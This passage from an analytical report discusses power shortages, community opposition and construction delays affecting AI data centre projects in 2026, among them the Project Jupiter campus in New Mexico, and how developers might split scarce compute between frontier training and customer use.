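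The shortage of electricity is easier to measure. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half the world's data centre projects due that year could be late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gave the same proportion in July. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that as much as 11 GW of the capacity promised for 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. That is almost five times the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates American moratoria have delayed. But the two figures cover different areas and years, and Sightline lists community opposition among the causes of delay, along with limited power and a lack of grid equipment.

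Shortages and opposition also make each other worse. Residents object to data centres partly because scarce electricity raises their bills. Developers respond by building their own gas plants, which residents also oppose. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, is short of power partly for political reasons, because regulators blocked a gas pipeline for it. Oracle issued a formal notice to protect itself if the project is late or cancelled.

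A shortage of chips or power limits both frontier training and everyday use, and the developer decides which to cut. If it expects a better model to bring in more money than extra customers would, it can raise prices or limit use and keep training. The public would then notice the shortage well before it slowed frontier progress.
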